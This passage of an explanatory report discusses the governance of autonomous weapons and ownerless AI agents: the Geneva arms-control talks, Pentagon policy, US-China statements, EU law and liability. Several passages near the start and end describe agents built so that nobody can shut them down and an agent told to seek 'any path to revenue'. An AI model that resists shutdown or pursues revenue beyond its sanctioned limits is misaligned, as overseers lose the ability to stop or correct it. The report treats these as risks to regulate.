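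Armed forces have already used proofs to make their machines harder to attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. A commander has good reason to want such a proof because it makes a drone harder to hijack. The proof can be checked before the flight, so it need not slow the drone's reactions.

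Limits that can stop a weapon from working are less attractive to armies. A chip that requires a regular supply of tokens needs a communications link, but armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming breaks those links. If a drone shuts down whenever its surroundings look wrong, an enemy can disable it by making them look wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise a similar danger in hardware that destroys its own keys when it detects tampering.

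Commanders can also make a working safeguard useless. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. The Air Force has denied it. If the claim is true, a proof that the lock opened only with the right code would have added little protection.

A trading firm should welcome a proved spending limit, since a working one would have stopped Knight Capital's runaway trades. But those trades began on a server that a technician had forgotten to update, and a proof about the new software would not have shown what was running there. Dickson raises the same difficulty for AI, where a customer who receives a valid proof still has to find out whether it describes the machine in use.

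The harder question for a trader is whether verified programs can make as much money as neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse on the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance once researchers have extracted the network's algorithm. A small network that adds numbers is not enough evidence to decide between these views. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, the first firm to give up its unverified models will lose money to its rivals. A global rule enforced by chips would remove that disadvantage, but it would need the kind of international agreement that ARIA no longer counts on.

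Speed also matters during development, because engineers must repeat at least part of a proof whenever the software changes. A drone maker that updates its software every week cannot wait two months for each proof, but it might accept a delay of an afternoon.

People who sell tokens tied to an AI agent have the least reason to accept an off-switch that has been proved to work, because some of their buyers are paying for an agent that nobody can stop. They could instead use formal verification to prove to buyers that even the agent's creator cannot shut it down.

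## What rules apply to these systems now?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and courts must apply laws meant for companies, partnerships and products to an ownerless AI agent. A rule can reduce the danger only if it binds the armies and speculators under most pressure to give up control, and if somebody can check that they comply. It must also cover unintended behaviour, not just deliberate misuse. The rules for financial markets are the most developed, since regulators can demand a firm's records and require limits and kill functions.

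The general law of war already applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but armies conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. The law is weaker on accidents. War-crimes prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, so a commander whose drone mistook a bus for a troop carrier would probably have committed no crime if he had good reason to trust the drone.

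### Talks that one country can stop

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980, has 128 member states, which add protocols that each cover one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites this ban as a precedent. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, while Ukraine and Russia both rely on drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

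The members decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could therefore refuse to join a ban, but the consensus rule also allows it to stop the others from adopting one.

Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted a report on its last three years of work on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's Dutch chair said members had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what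 effects to expect, which would cover unintended behaviour. But the report is not binding, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That description may leave out much of the autonomy now in use. For example, a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has chosen seems to fall outside it, since a person selected the target.

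### The mandate of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do with the experts' work. In August the UN and the Red Cross had jointly called the meeting "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) adds in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29.

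Schialer's plan had clear majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters then weakened it to win over the two countries. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Later versions proposed a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

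The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, they will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the members will decide. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, it had accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. China supported further rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

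Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. The experts previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), and they must now write the instrument itself. Both mandates leave open whether it will be legally binding, and Russia or the United States can still block the draft at the end.

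The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm backing, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The count may therefore include states that would reject the negotiated text.

### Going round the veto

Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of its members, 65 of 128, to call a conference on a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But some of them might not want to negotiate despite American and Russian objections, and the new conference could adopt the consensus rule again.

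Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel landmines. After talks in Geneva produced only partial limits, a group of states negotiated a full ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, and they would have a stronger reason to leave if their enemies had weapons that reacted faster.

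A treaty that the leading powers don't join could still influence them, because companies that sell to many armies may prefer one design that all their customers can legally buy. The treaty would have the least effect on armies already fighting each other with drones.

### Could inspectors recognise an unpredictable weapon?

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. These rules would prohibit a drone that hunts soldiers on its own, but an Iron Dome battery, which shoots at rockets, could stay in service within the limits.

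The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses unintended behaviour more directly than any rule now in force. Enforcing it would require a threshold. Suppose a treaty allowed a weapon only if it chose a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* tests would be

0.999^*n*

which falls below 5% at about 3,000 tests. An inspector would therefore need 3,000 tests without a mistake to be reasonably confident, and would have to repeat them after every software update. The tests would still reveal little about camouflage the enemy had not yet invented.

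Limits on area and duration are easier to check after an attack, if the weapon keeps a secure record of where and when it operated. But the CCW has no inspectors, and a state at war is unlikely to give its records to outsiders. Inspectors would also learn little from examining the hardware beforehand, since new orders can take the operator out of the decision.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

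The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. They must stay within the time and area their commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Designers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause an unintended attack or loss of control.

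Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Two exceptions apply where the pressure for speed is greatest. Supervised defences against fast or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles are exempt if they do not select people as targets, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for an urgent military need.

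The directive covers accidents well, but it leaves out two of the systems most relevant to escalation. It excludes cyber weapons, which can act within seconds. It also applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a language model that advises a general to attack, as long as a person gives the order.

Congress can check some of this. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and report to them each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Foreign governments get no comparable access. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

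The requirement for appropriate human judgement still applied in December 2026, although the Pentagon had by then refused to let Anthropic impose a stricter limit by contract.

### Judgement or control?

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. No treaty defines it. Most versions require people to understand the weapon and where it will operate, and to be able to limit or stop its use of force.

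The American standard requires people to make a sound decision to use the weapon, and allows the right amount of human involvement to vary. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy radars anywhere in a ten-kilometre zone during the next two hours. She has good intelligence, the drone has performed well in tests, and jamming will cut her link to it. Her decision to launch could count as appropriate judgement. It is less clear that she has meaningful control, because an ambulance with an unusual transmitter might enter the zone after an hour and she could not call the drone back. Someone who favours a standard of meaningful control would probably want a smaller zone or a shorter mission.

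American officials have objected that more direct control can produce worse results. For example, a guided missile that corrects its own course may kill fewer civilians than a shell for which a soldier chose every setting. This is a fair objection to requiring a person to steer the weapon, but most advocates of meaningful control do not ask for that.

Requiring a person to approve each attack sounds like the strictest rule, but it can also fail to ensure control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado approved the shot, with about a minute to decide. Officials would have to ask whether that was enough time for proper judgement under the American standard, or for meaningful control under the campaigners' standard. If a treaty used either phrase without saying how much time and information an operator needs, the armies under the most pressure would set those requirements themselves.

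### Promises between governments

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The exchanges in 2026 covered more topics but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

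Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

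"Involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who switched on the system a week earlier. Without an agreed text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise.

Other statements have been written, but the most important countries have not signed them. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

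The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

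| Statement | Who is bound by a promise | What others could check | Unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, September | The two leading AI powers | Whether the channel works | Covered if they report accidents |
| US–China, November | The same two, on differing accounts | Nothing specific | Not addressed in detail |
| A Coruña declaration | 35 states, without the US or China | Published policies, but few operations | Covered by testing |
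| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies, without the US, China, Google or Meta | Whether tests and alerts take place | Covered by incident alerts |

The incident channel looks the most useful of these for preventing an accidental war, because it connects the two governments most likely to misread each other's machines. They were probably able to agree on it because it doesn't require either to limit its weapons.

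### Civilian laws that leave armies out

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same recognition software to an army and a border police force, the Act can apply to the police version but not the army's. South Korea's AI law also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence.

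European lawmakers justified their exemption partly by arguing that the law of war is better suited to weapons. The Geneva talks have not produced detailed rules, which weakens that argument. An AI program that sorts job applications in Europe faces more specific legal requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight than one that selects targets.

### Who pays when an agent has no owner?

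An AI agent cannot be a defendant in any ordinary sense because the law does not treat it as a person, so a victim has to find a human or a company to sue. Utah has even barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person.

Responsibility is easy to assign when a business uses an agent to deal with customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense against a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

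Holding the creator liable is harder if they have released the agent and kept no control over it. The victim could sue for negligence, but would normally have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm. An instruction like Automaton's, to seek "any path to revenue", would help to show that fraud was foreseeable. Foreseeability would be harder to show if the harm came from emergent behaviour.

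Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. New European rules extend this liability to software, including AI, that makers put on the market from December 9, 2026. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a bad trade. They also exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which could include an agent that a hobbyist releases for anyone to download.

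People who buy an agent's token may risk losing more than they paid for it. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let a lawsuit against Lido, a blockchain venture run by votes of its token holders, proceed on the theory that it was a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts. The judge kept three large investment firms in the case because the plaintiff had alleged that they took part in running Lido, and dismissed a fourth because the plaintiff had not alleged this about it. By that reasoning, people who vote on an agent's character and purpose, as Spore.fun's token holders did, would face a greater risk of liability than people who only trade the token.

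Other rules reward developers for giving up control. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hide where money came from, after North Korean hackers used it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in blocking the programs that nobody could change or control, because they were not property. The European Union's regulation on crypto-assets is also meant to exclude fully decentralised services with no intermediary. A speculator who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to build something that nobody can stop.

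### An operator for every agent

Some researchers want every agent to be traceable to a person or company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an AI system carry an identifier that others could use to look up information such as who runs it and what incidents it has been involved in. A bank or website could refuse to deal with an agent without one.

Such a rule would work best if it applied to hosts, exchanges and payment companies, since an anonymous developer can ignore it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. SporeStack runs a server marketplace that does not verify its customers' identity. Agents could also move to hosts in countries without the rule, or pay someone to let them use their identity.

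Identifying the person behind an agent also does little for victims if that person has no money. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage and its wallet holds $114,000, as the original Spore.fun agent's did in 2025. The victims recover about 11% of their losses. The operator also has too little reason to prevent the accident. A $50,000 precaution that removes a 10% chance of it prevents an expected loss of $100,000, but saves an operator who can lose only the wallet just $11,400. Compulsory insurance could correct this, as it does for cars, because an insurer would charge more for an agent without safeguards. It would also cover accidents that nobody intended. Insurers may struggle to price cover for agents that change their own code.

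Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. They placed agents that write and run their own code at the top of their scale of autonomy. That definition is now too broad for a legal ban, because programmers use such agents every day and can stop them at once. A narrower law could require anyone who releases an agent to keep a working way to shut it down. Inspectors could test a registered agent's shutdown switch in minutes, and the switch would work whether the agent's behaviour was malicious or accidental. The law would be hardest to enforce against sellers of tokens who advertise that no such switch exists, although their advertisements would make them easy to find.
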